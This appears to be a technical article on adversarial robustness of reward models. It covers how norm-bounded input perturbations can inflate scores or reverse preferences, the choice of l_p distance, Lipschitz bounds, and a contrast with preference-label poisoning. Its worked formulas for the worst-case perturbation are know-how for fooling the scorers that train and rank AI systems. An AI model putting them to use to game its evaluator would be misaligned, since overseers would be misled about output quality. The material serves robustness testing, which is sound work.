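# Small input changes and reward model scores: norm-bounded perturbations, the choice of distance, and comparison with label poisoning

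## Reward models, small input changes and the norms that measure them

A reward model is a learned function that gives a response, or an image with its prompt, a score that estimates how much people would prefer it. Developers of language models and image generators use that score in place of human judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect at scale. Like other neural networks, a reward model can give quite different outputs for two inputs that a person would hardly tell apart. Research on this sensitivity takes its vocabulary from earlier work on image classifiers, in which a tester changes an input, keeps the change within a fixed distance, and measures how far the output moves. The results depend on how distance is defined, because a change can be small by one measure and large by another.

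### What goes in and what comes out

For text, the input is a prompt and one response. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), started with a language model already trained on human demonstrations. The team removed its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into word predictions, and trained the rest to output a single number. Reward models are usually still built in much the same way. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most add a small linear layer to a language model and compute the score from the internal state at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a size range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters, and the experiments in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) include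 a model with 340 billion.

The term "reward model" also covers models that give a single response many scores. An outcome reward model estimates, at every token, the chance that the final answer will be correct, and a process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning. A tester therefore has to state which of these scores the test tracks.

For images, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, built a model that extracts features from the prompt and the picture, combines them, and passes the result through a small network that outputs one number. They trained it on 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts, minus a share of the prompts held back for testing. On the test comparisons, the model agreed with the human ordering 65.1 percent of the time, close to the 65.3 percent rate at which their annotators agreed with each other. The InstructGPT figures are a little higher: 72.6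 percent agreement among the labelers who supplied the training data, and 69.6 percent accuracy for reward models predicting the preferences of labelers whose data they had not learned from. Reward models make many mistakes even when nobody has tampered with their input, and a test has to separate those mistakes from the ones that tampering causes.

The best-known use of the scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The InstructGPT team added a penalty for drifting from the starting model, to limit over-optimisation of an imperfect score. A developer can also leave the generator unchanged, sample several outputs and keep the highest-scoring one, as Xu and colleagues did with batches of 64 images. They also ranked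 six image generators by average score. On prompts from real users, this ranking matched the human ranking exactly, while the older CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its caption, had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking.

The harm from an inflated score depends on how the score is used. When a developer is picking the best of several outputs, it results in one bad pick. In a ranking, it can put the wrong system on top. In training, the harm can build up, because the algorithm keeps adjusting the generator towards whatever earns the undeserved score.

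### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label marking which was preferred. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. The usual way to connect these comparisons to a score for a single response is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default objective for training reward models on pairwise data.

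The model assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength p, and that the chance of an item winning a comparison is its share of the combined strength:

P(a preferred to b) = p(a) / (p(a) + p(b))

Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p(a) = e^r(a), allows the scores to take any value, negative ones included. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(a) then gives

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

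where σ, the logistic or sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity inside the brackets matters so much that it has its own name. The margin of a preference pair is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other. A margin of 0 corresponds to a coin toss, a margin of 1 to a probability of 0.73, and a margin of 2 to 0.88.

Training adjusts the network to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

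loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)),

averaged over all pairs. A pair with a margin of 2 contributes 0.13 to the loss, a pair with equal scores 0.69, and a pair that the model has in the wrong order by 2 contributes 2.13. The push that a pair exerts on the parameters carries the weight 1 − σ(margin), as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes. That weight is one half at a margin of zero, approaches one for pairs in the wrong order and fades away as the margin grows. So training more or less leaves a pair alone once its scores are well apart. Nothing in the loss refers to inputs a short distance away from the two responses, either.

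### Why a test should look at margins

Add the same constant c to every reward and the loss does not move:

σ((r(a) + c) − (r(b) + c)) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

The level of the scores is therefore arbitrary. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the learned reward converges to the true one only up to an additive constant. The InstructGPT team had to set the level by hand, and shifted its scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and the constant cancels. A score of 3 on one prompt therefore need not be better than a score of 1 on another. Xu and colleagues could still rank image generators by average score, since every generator had produced images for the same prompts.

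Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores, or margin, is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first response to the second. Raising one response's score by 1 therefore multiplies its odds against any response with an unchanged score by about 2.7. Whether such a rise matters in practice depends on the original margin. Suppose response A scores 3.1 and response B scores 2.7, so that the margin is 0.4 and A is preferred with probability 0.60. A small change to B that raises its score by 0.5 makes the margin −0.1, and B now ranks first. If the margin had been 4, the same rise would have reduced it to 3.5 and lowered the probability that A is preferred only from 0.98 to 0.97.

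The average rise in score alone does not distinguish these two cases. The useful figures are the change in the raw score, the margin before and after, and the share of pairs whose order reverses. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) counts reversals only among pairs that the model originally ordered correctly, which keeps the model's ordinary errors out of the result. The reversal rate still depends on the test set, because nearly tied pairs flip easily, so two teams using different pairs can get very different rates from the same model.

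Raw scores still matter when a filter keeps every output above a fixed score, and the tester should then count how many outputs cross that threshold. Comparing two reward models is harder, since one may spread its scores twice as widely as the other. A common reference point helps. For one set of results, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* expresses each score relative to what the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets on the same prompt.

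### Measuring the size of a change

To a neural network a grey-scale image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, and a colour image has three for each pixel. Call the original x and the changed version x′. The perturbation δ is the difference, δ = x′ − x, and it is a list of the same length. A norm turns the list into a single size. The l_p family, in the form that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use, is

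‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Larger values of p give more weight to the largest entries, and in the limit only the largest one matters. At the other extreme, l_0 counts the changed entries and is not strictly a norm. For a three-pixel image and the perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), the four usual measures are as follows.

| Measure | How to compute it | Value for δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
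| l_0 | count the entries that are not zero | 2 |
| l_1 | add up the absolute values | 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7 |
| l_2 | square, add, take the square root | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| l_∞ | take the largest absolute value | 0.4 |

The budget ε is the largest size that the tester permits, so the rule is ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in whichever measure the tester has picked, and ε is meaningless unless that measure is named. With a budget of 0.45, this perturbation is allowed under l_∞ but too large under l_1 and l_2. The measures can differ much more in bigger images. Adding 0.1 to all 784 pixels of a small image gives an l_∞ size of 0.1, an l_2 size of 2.8 and an l_1 size of 78.4, whereas turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 in all four measures.

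Papers also differ in how they scale pixel values and calculate distances. Carlini and Wagner use pixel values from 0 to 1, while others use 0 to 255, and for colour images their l_0 counts changed pixels instead of changed colour values. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, divided the sum of squared changes by the number of pixels before taking the square root, so their distortion of 0.06 for a 784-pixel image is an ordinary l_2 distance of about 1.7.

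Once a norm and a budget ε are chosen, testing a reward model becomes an optimisation problem. For a fixed prompt, the task is to find the δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε that maximises r(x + δ), or minimises it if the aim is to lower a good output's score. For images, every pixel must also stay within its valid range. The result is reported as a score change at a stated budget. Alternatively, one can fix the outcome, such as a reversed preference, and look for the smallest δ that produces it, in which case the result is a distance.

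Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric perfectly matches human perception, and they decline to say which is best. These norms suit text even less well, because words are discrete and can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

### When the change happens, and what the tester has access to

A perturbation in this sense changes the input to a finished model. The model's parameters stay the same, so only the altered input gets a new score. Altering the training data changes the parameters, and potentially every score the model later gives. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the first case evasion and the second poisoning, and covers them in separate chapters. Both kinds of attack have budgets. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024)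 also uses δ for the change, but its budget B is the number of preference labels an attacker may reverse in the training data, so it can't be compared directly with ε, which limits the size of an input change.

The tester's access to the model also needs to be established. In the white-box setting, the tester has the architecture and all the parameters, and can compute how the score responds to each part of the input. In the black-box setting, the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs, or cannot do even that and has to work on a substitute model and hope the result carries over. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access and defend the assumption as conservative and realistic, because someone with black-box access can train a substitute and attack that. Testers of reward models often have white-box access without needing a substitute. For example, the four reward models in *Preference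 Instability in Reward Models* are all on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. A tester may also know the model but not its training data, or the reverse, and Wu and colleagues specify the two kinds of knowledge separately.

### From classifiers to reward models

The current line of work began with image classifiers, although spammers were already getting past simple filters in 2004 by adding innocent words. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest l_2 change that would push an image into a wrong class, and named the results adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, distortions of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while the network still classified 51 percent of images correctly under random noise more than fifteen times as strong. Some of the examples also fooled networks trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy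 (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single gradient step under an l_∞ budget, and changed the label of a photograph with an ε of 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner introduced attacks for l_0, l_2 and l_∞. These succeeded every time against defensive distillation, a training method that had appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combined attack and defence in one formula, in which training minimises the loss that the worst permitted perturbation can cause. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept over 89 percent accuracy on digits but only 46 percent on small colour photographs. Classifiers are still under study, as in *Most Convolutional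 Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), but researchers have since extended the work to models that assign scores. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* produced adversarial responses for three leading text reward models, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* used rewrites meant to preserve the meaning. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, applied l_∞ budgets to images scored by automated judges, which are general-purpose models prompted to give a rating. These judges rate on a fixed scale and their scores do not come from a Bradley-Terry loss, so their raw scores are meaningful on their own.

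## Why a small change can move a reward score

A reward model receives an ordinary-sized colour image as more than a hundred thousand numbers. Changing each number by an amount too small to notice can still shift the score a lot if the effects all move it in the same direction. The size of the possible shift depends mostly on how large the perturbation is allowed to be and how steeply the score changes at the original input.

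### The largest change a budget allows

The gradient of the reward, written ∇r, lists one slope for each input value. If the slope for some pixel value is 0.001, raising that value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.00001. Write g for the gradient at the original input x. For small changes the score follows these slopes:

r(x + δ) ≈ r(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

This is the first-order approximation. With it, the tester only has to make the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ as large as the budget allows.

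Under an l_∞ limit of ε, each entry of δ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, independently of the others. The sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. Each term then contributes ε|gᵢ|, for a total of ε‖g‖₁. Under an l_2 limit, the sum equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between g and δ, so the best δ has length ε and points along the gradient, for a total of ε‖g‖₂. Under an l_1 limit, the sizes of the changes can add up to at most ε, and moving value i by one unit raises the sum by at most |gᵢ|. The best δ therefore changes only the value with the steepest slope, for a total of ε‖g‖_∞.

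All three results follow one rule, which Hölder's inequality extends to every p from 1 upwards:

largest first-order change within ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε = ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm with exponent q is the dual norm. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves the rule for the loss of a classifier. The argument also applies to a reward model, because it needs only a differentiable function that outputs one number. For a three-value input with g = (6, −3, 2) and ε = 0.1, the rule gives the following.

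| Budget | Best δ | Value of δ | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | ε · sign(g) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | ε‖g‖₁ = 1.1 |
| l_2 | ε · g / ‖g‖₂ | (0.086, −0.043, 0.029) | ε‖g‖₂ = 0.7 |
| l_1 | all of ε on the steepest value | (0.1, 0, 0) | ε‖g‖_∞ = 0.6 |

On a photograph, the l_∞ perturbation looks like faint grain of equal strength everywhere, including plain areas such as sky. The l_2 perturbation also touches nearly every pixel, but it is strong where the score is sensitive and almost absent elsewhere. The l_1 perturbation changes one colour channel of one pixel. Because a pixel value can't leave its valid range, a larger l_1 budget also changes the value that affects the score next most strongly, and so on, producing a scatter of saturated dots. To lower a score, the tester reverses the sign of every entry in the perturbation.

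For an l_∞ budget, the solution is the single gradient step that Goodfellow and colleagues used on classifiers. They point out that for logistic regression, a linear model, this step is exactly the worst perturbation allowed. For text, the same algebra applies to embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent tokens. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) train reward models using an l_2 budget around token embeddings. The best δ within that budget usually lands between tokens, at a point that no actual text produces.

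### When a preference reverses

Take a preference pair with preferred response a, other response b and margin m = r(a) − r(b) > 0. Write g_a and g_b for the gradients at the two responses. To first order, the order of the pair can reverse when

- only b may change: ε‖g_b‖_q > m
- only a may change: ε‖g_a‖_q > m
- both may change, each within its own budget ε: ε(‖g_a‖_q + ‖g_b‖_q) > m

Dividing the margin m by the gradient norms gives the smallest budget that reverses the pair, for example m/‖g_b‖_q when only b may change. If the two gradients are equally large, allowing both responses to change halves that budget. If the responses instead share a single l_2 budget, the largest change in the margin is ε√(‖g_a‖₂² + ‖g_b‖₂²), so with equally large gradients the required budget falls only by a factor of √2. A change to the prompt moves both scores, and an equal rise in both leaves the margin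 unchanged, so only the difference between their gradients with respect to the prompt matters.

The right condition for success depends on whether an attacker controls one response, as when submitting a single output to a contest, or the whole batch. Researchers also count success differently. In their tests of token and word edits, Tamber and colleagues edit the rejected response and require it to outscore the chosen one. When they insert an unrelated sentence into a chosen response, however, they count any rise in its score, even though this widens the margin. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) perturbs only the preferred response and reports the percentage fall in its win rate. One of the searches in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* stops once the reward difference reaches zero, so a tie is enough. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* also requires a more trusted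 scorer, such as a human or a stronger model, to rank the two responses the other way. This matters whenever a change might alter the real quality of a response. Success rates under these rules are not directly comparable because they measure different things.

### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented, to show the size of the effect. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let every entry of the gradient have size 0.001, some positive and some negative, and let the l_∞ budget be 8/255, or eight steps of an 8-bit image. The worst-case change in score is

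150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.72

Each pixel value contributes only about 0.00003 to that total.

If coin tosses replace the chosen signs, each value still moves by exactly 8/255 but in a random direction, and the contributions mostly cancel. Their total has mean zero and standard deviation √150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012. The two perturbations have the same size under every l_p norm, yet the worst-case one moves the score √150,528 ≈ 388 times as far as a typical random one. Even the best of a million random perturbations would typically raise the score by only about 0.06. A reward model's stability under random noise is therefore very weak evidence about its worst case.

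Suppose only the lower-scoring image changes and the original margin is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73 that people prefer the other image. The worst-case perturbation takes the margin to 1 − 4.72 = −3.72 and the probability to 0.024. A budget of about 1.7/255 is already enough to reverse the ranking.

If the gradient is ten times smaller, at 0.0001 per value, the same budget changes the score by only 0.47. The margin falls to 0.53 and the probability to 0.63, but the preference stays the same. Changing both images reduces the margin to 0.06, which is just enough to keep the preference. Reversing it by changing only one image takes a budget of about 17/255.

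With an l_2 budget of 8/255 instead, the steeper model's score could change by only 0.012. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest scaling budgets as ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p), where d is the number of input values, so that the typical change per pixel stays the same. The matching l_2 budget is then about 12.2, and the worst-case change is again 4.72.

### Is high dimension to blame?

One possible explanation for the effect is the number of input values, here 150,528, whose contributions add up. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument for a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m (not a margin here). Under an l_∞ budget of ε, the largest change in the model's output is εmn, which grows with n while the l_∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. They concluded that a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

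Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score also grows with n if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the ratio of the change to the score stays constant. They tested this by training a linear classifier to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, first at 28 × 28 pixels and then at 200 × 200. Both versions had an error rate of 2.7 percent. They needed an l_2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones to make the classifier mislabel 99 percent of the test digits. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, both perturbations come to 0.16, so the classifier was no easier to fool with fifty times as many dimensions.

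They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The images have 100 × 100 pixels, the left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half, so an attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary, and a person would then also see an image halfway between the classes. Although the input has 10,000 dimensions, the classifier's slopes are concentrated in the pixels that distinguish the two classes.

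The formula ε‖g‖₁ helps sort out the disagreement, because ‖g‖₁ is the number of values times the average size of a slope. Enlarging the constructed image to 448 × 448 gives it four times as many values. If the slopes stay at 0.001, the worst-case change grows fourfold, to 18.9. If they halve, shrinking with the square root of the number of values, it doubles to 9.4. If they shrink fourfold, it stays at 4.72. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the square-root case holds for a broad class of networks at the start of training, because the usual random starting weights shrink at that rate. They then enlarged small colour photographs from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. After ordinary training, sensitivity still grew with the square root of the number of values. Stronger training against perturbations slowed this growth and eventually removed it.

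The linear classifier of Tanay and Griffin behaves like the full-proportion case, so the two experiments are compatible. In high dimensions, many small effects can add up, and training determines how large those effects are. The margin also matters. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a small perturbation can flip the classification of a linear classifier with weights w only if the score w·x is small compared with the size of w. None of this predicts the slopes of a particular reward model, so a tester has to measure the gradient. The theorem does not even cover networks with residual connections, which include transformers, the usual architecture for text reward models.

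### When the first-order estimate fails

The formula assumes that the slopes at the original input stay the same across the whole budget. If the score curves, the slopes change, and the error grows roughly with the square of the step. Suppose curvature takes 2 points off the constructed example at the full budget, so the score rises by 2.72 instead of 4.72. At a quarter of the budget, it takes only about 0.13 off a predicted rise of 1.18. Curvature in the other direction makes the estimate too low. Where the gradient is close to zero, the formula predicts almost no change, even if the score climbs steeply a short distance away. A simple check is to apply the same perturbation at a quarter, half and all of the budget and see whether the score changes in proportion.

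The gradient of the training loss carries the weight 1 − σ(m), which is only 0.018 when the margin m is 4. If a perturbation lowers that margin by 5, the first-order estimate is that the loss rises by 0.09, but it actually rises by about 1.3. A tester who uses the loss gradient to measure sensitivity will therefore judge well-separated pairs to be much safer than they are. The gradient of the score or the margin does not have this problem.

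The evidence on curvature in classifiers is mixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average gradient size closely predicted vulnerability across several training methods, even when the attack took many steps. But their budget in that experiment was only 0.5 percent of the pixel range, about a sixth of 8/255. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the path between an image and its perturbed version in piecewise linear networks, whose input space divides into regions where the output is exactly linear. The two images lay in different regions, and there was more non-linearity along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. Both findings can be right, since the output's slope may change many times along a path while the output still rises at about its initial rate.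 But the linear estimate is least reliable in the direction in which the tester uses it, which is why stronger tests such as projected gradient descent (PGD) recompute the gradient after every step.

### What a Lipschitz constant guarantees

Curvature cannot break a Lipschitz bound. A reward model has Lipschitz bound K, for a given norm, if

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′

The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, note that for a differentiable function with one output, it equals the largest dual norm of the gradient over the input space. This is the first-order formula with the steepest gradient in place of the local one. A change within a budget of ε can move the score by at most Kε. Therefore, changing one response cannot reverse a preference with margin m if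 ε < m/K, and changing both cannot reverse it if ε < m/(2K).

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, presented what they describe as the first guarantees of this type for individual inputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) also treats each input separately. It divides the gap between two class scores by a local Lipschitz constant, which has to hold only near that input. The local constant is never larger than the global one and is often much smaller, so dividing by it often gives a much larger safe radius.

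Computing K exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known, and most researchers use an upper bound. The simplest is the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input in l_2. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this product as arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but notes that it can be much larger than K.

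*Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) gives two reasons why the product bound can be loose. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next layer stretches most. The bound also has to cover every possible input, while real data occupy a small part of the space. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes a refinement by Virmaux and Scaman that accounts for alignment. For independent random directions in high dimension, the best achievable overlap between two layers tends to 1/π. Each junction between layers could then shrink the bound to about a third, so ten junctions could shrink it almost 100,000-fold.

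Upper bounds are far above measured values even in small networks. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a product bound of 997.54, a tighter bound of 406.72, and a largest observed value of 27.93. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, Khromov and Singh found that the product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the largest gradient norm in a sample of images. Converting an l_2 bound for use with an l_∞ budget loosens it further, because the conversion multiplies K by up to the square root of the number of input values, which is 388 for the constructed image. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) also reports that its global bound is loose under l_∞.

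Transformers make matters worse because their standard attention layers, which combine information across tokens, have no finite global Lipschitz constant. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), finite bounds exist if the input stays within a bounded region, but they grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the input. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the architecture so that a global bound exists. Their 145-million-parameter language model reached 21 percent accuracy on internet text with a bound below 10, against 39.4 percent for the baseline. Matching the baseline's accuracy raised the bound to 10^264. A reward model with that bound and a margin of 1 would have a guaranteed safe radius of 10^−264, which is useless. Yet the network's largest internal activation in a batch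 of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so it was operating far from its theoretical worst case.

The largest gradient norm over a sample of inputs is a lower bound on K, and Khromov and Singh argue that it tracks behaviour on real data much better than the product bound does. In a two-dimensional problem small enough to check with a million points, sampling the training data gave 135.8, the dense check gave 144.2 and the product bound was 389.1. Sampling is good evidence about typical sensitivity, but it doesn't guarantee an upper bound because the sample may have missed a steeper spot. A tester who reports a Lipschitz figure should state whether it is a lower or an upper bound.

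### Comparing two reward models

Multiplying a reward model's scores by ten leaves its ranking of responses unchanged but makes its gradients, margins, Lipschitz constant and score changes ten times as large. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues similarly note that rescaling a classifier's weights changes the measured damage without changing any decisions.

Dividing a score change by the model's typical margin removes the arbitrary scale. The median absolute margin over a shared set of unmodified pairs is a reasonable choice of typical margin. Suppose that a perturbation moves model A's scores by 0.5 and model B's by 2, and that their median margins are 1 and 10. A's scores then move by 0.5 of its median margin and B's by 0.2, so A's preferences are more fragile even though B's scores move four times as far.

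*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* uses another scale, normalising each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This works well for comparing scores with a common pool of responses. Over a mixed set of prompts, however, the standard deviation includes differences in the general level of scores between prompts, which don't affect the margin between two answers to the same prompt. A model whose score levels vary widely between prompts would therefore look steadier than it is at choosing between such answers.

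A median also hides the close pairs, which reverse first. The smallest reversing budget, m/‖g‖_q, avoids both problems because it is calculated for each pair and the scale of the rewards cancels, leaving a distance in the input. In the constructed example, it is 1.7/255 for the steep model and 17/255 for the shallow one. Plotting it for every pair in a shared test set shows what share of each model's preferences would reverse at each budget, as far as the first-order estimate holds.

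## Choosing a distance and a budget for images

The smallest budget that reverses a preference is a distance in pixel values, such as 1.7/255. Whether a reversal at that distance is a fault in the reward model depends on what people see. If the changed image looks the same as the original, its score should hardly move. If people can see the change and like the image less because of it, a lower score is correct. An l_p norm measures only differences between pixel values, so a tester needs separate evidence of how changes within the budget look to people.

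### What each norm allows

An l_0 budget allows a few large changes, such as bright specks or a small sticker. An l_1 budget limits the total change, which the tester can concentrate on a few pixels or spread thinly over many. An l_2 budget limits the sum of the squared changes, often called the energy, so large changes use up disproportionately more of it. One change of 1 uses as much energy as a hundred changes of 0.1. An l_∞ budget allows a faint change everywhere because, as *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes, it does not limit how many pixels can change.

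Three changes to a grey image of 32 × 32 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, show how far the norms can disagree.

| Change | l_0 | l_1 | l_2 | l_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moves by 8/255 | 1,024 | 32.1 | 1.0 | 0.031 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black and white stripes, one pixel wide, shift by one pixel | 1,024 | 1,024 | 32 | 1 |

Under l_2, a faint change to the whole image is the same size as a single white dot. Under l_∞, the dot is the same size as the shifted stripes. The shift swaps black and white at every pixel, so no change to an image with this many pixels can be larger under any of the four measures, and a budget large enough to include the shift would include every possible image. Yet most people would have to line up the two striped pictures to tell them apart.

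The average change to each pixel value at a given l_2 distance also depends heavily on the number of pixels. A distance of 6 spread evenly over a 32 × 32 colour image changes each value by about 28/255. Over a 1,024 × 1,024 colour image, it changes each value by less than 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit file can store. The root-mean-square (RMS) change, which Szegedy and colleagues used, is comparable across image sizes because it divides the l_2 distance by the square root of the number of values.

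Goodfellow and colleagues originally argued for l_∞ on practical grounds, because digital devices round pixel values and so discard any change below a certain size. Tanay and Griffin call l_∞ a reasonable but arbitrary choice, because to a human observer the size of a change also depends on how many pixels it affects. The rounding argument also doesn't cover the common budget of 8/255, which is eight steps of an 8-bit image.

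### The case against l_p norms

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) distinguish two claims about norms and appearance. The first is that a small norm is necessary for similarity, meaning that every image that looks similar to the original lies within the budget. The second is that a small norm is sufficient, meaning that every image within the budget looks similar to the original. They conclude that neither claim holds for commonly used norms and budgets.

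Small shifts and rotations, as in the striped image, are evidence that a small distance is not necessary for two images to look alike. Sharif and colleagues measured two such changes to colour thumbnails of a dog and a horse. Both animals look much the same afterwards, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, the l_2 distance was at least 15.83, and some value moved by at least 0.87. According to *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), classifiers hardened against l_∞ perturbations still fail on small rotations and shifts, and testing with any single, simply defined type of perturbation is unlikely to be enough. A reward model that passes an l_∞ test could still change its ranking when someone crops a few pixels off an image.

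To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked them to label small images. One group saw the original images, another saw images altered to mislead only the classifier, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to mislead both people and the classifier. The last three columns give the average share of correct labels.

| Norm and images | Size of change | Originals | Ordinary attack | Attack on people too |
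|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_0, handwritten digits | 4 to 5 percent of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l_2, colour thumbnails | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l_∞, colour thumbnails | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited the digit images by hand until they looked like other digits. An algorithm made the thumbnails structurally less like the originals while keeping the norm fixed. A norm and a budget therefore don't determine whether people can still recognise an image.

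However, these budgets are large. An l_∞ distance of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the common 8/255. Moving every value of a colour thumbnail by 8/255 gives an l_2 distance of 1.7, compared with 6 in the study. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower thresholds might make it impossible to fool people, but might also prevent successful attacks on the classifier. On the other hand, labelling is a lenient test for a reward model, because a person may recognise a ship in a grainy picture and still prefer the clean version.

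In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied the opposite failure, in which a small change alters an image's meaning but not the model's output. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. Their automated method took a digit, found the closest training image of another class after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it. They also altered some digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if more than 70 percent of the labels agreed on a new digit.

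The automated l_0 changes succeeded 55 percent of the time, and the successful ones altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. With an l_∞ budget of 0.3, the success rate was 21 percent for automated changes and 26 percent for manual ones. At 0.4, the rates rose to 37 and 88 percent. Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier proven to keep its correct answer on 87 percent of the test digits under any l_∞ change of up to 0.4. On digits changed within that budget, it agreed with the human labels in 60 percent of the automated cases and 12 percent of the manual ones. Because the guarantee held, the classifier kept its old answer even after the digit itself had changed.

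The l_∞ budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are extreme for a photograph. At 0.5, a tester can turn every pixel of any image the same mid-grey, so no model can tell the images apart. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because researchers had trained models to withstand large budgets only on those images. They also show a photograph in which an l_2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, beside a copy with random noise of the same l_2 size. If the photograph has 224 × 224 pixels, an l_2 distance of 19 is an RMS change of about 12/255. At that image size, an l_2 budget that allows a change of 8/255 everywhere is 12.2, nearly two thirds of what the pineapple required. An l_∞ limit of 8/255 would almost certainly rule out the pineapple, because it needs large changes in one part of the picture.

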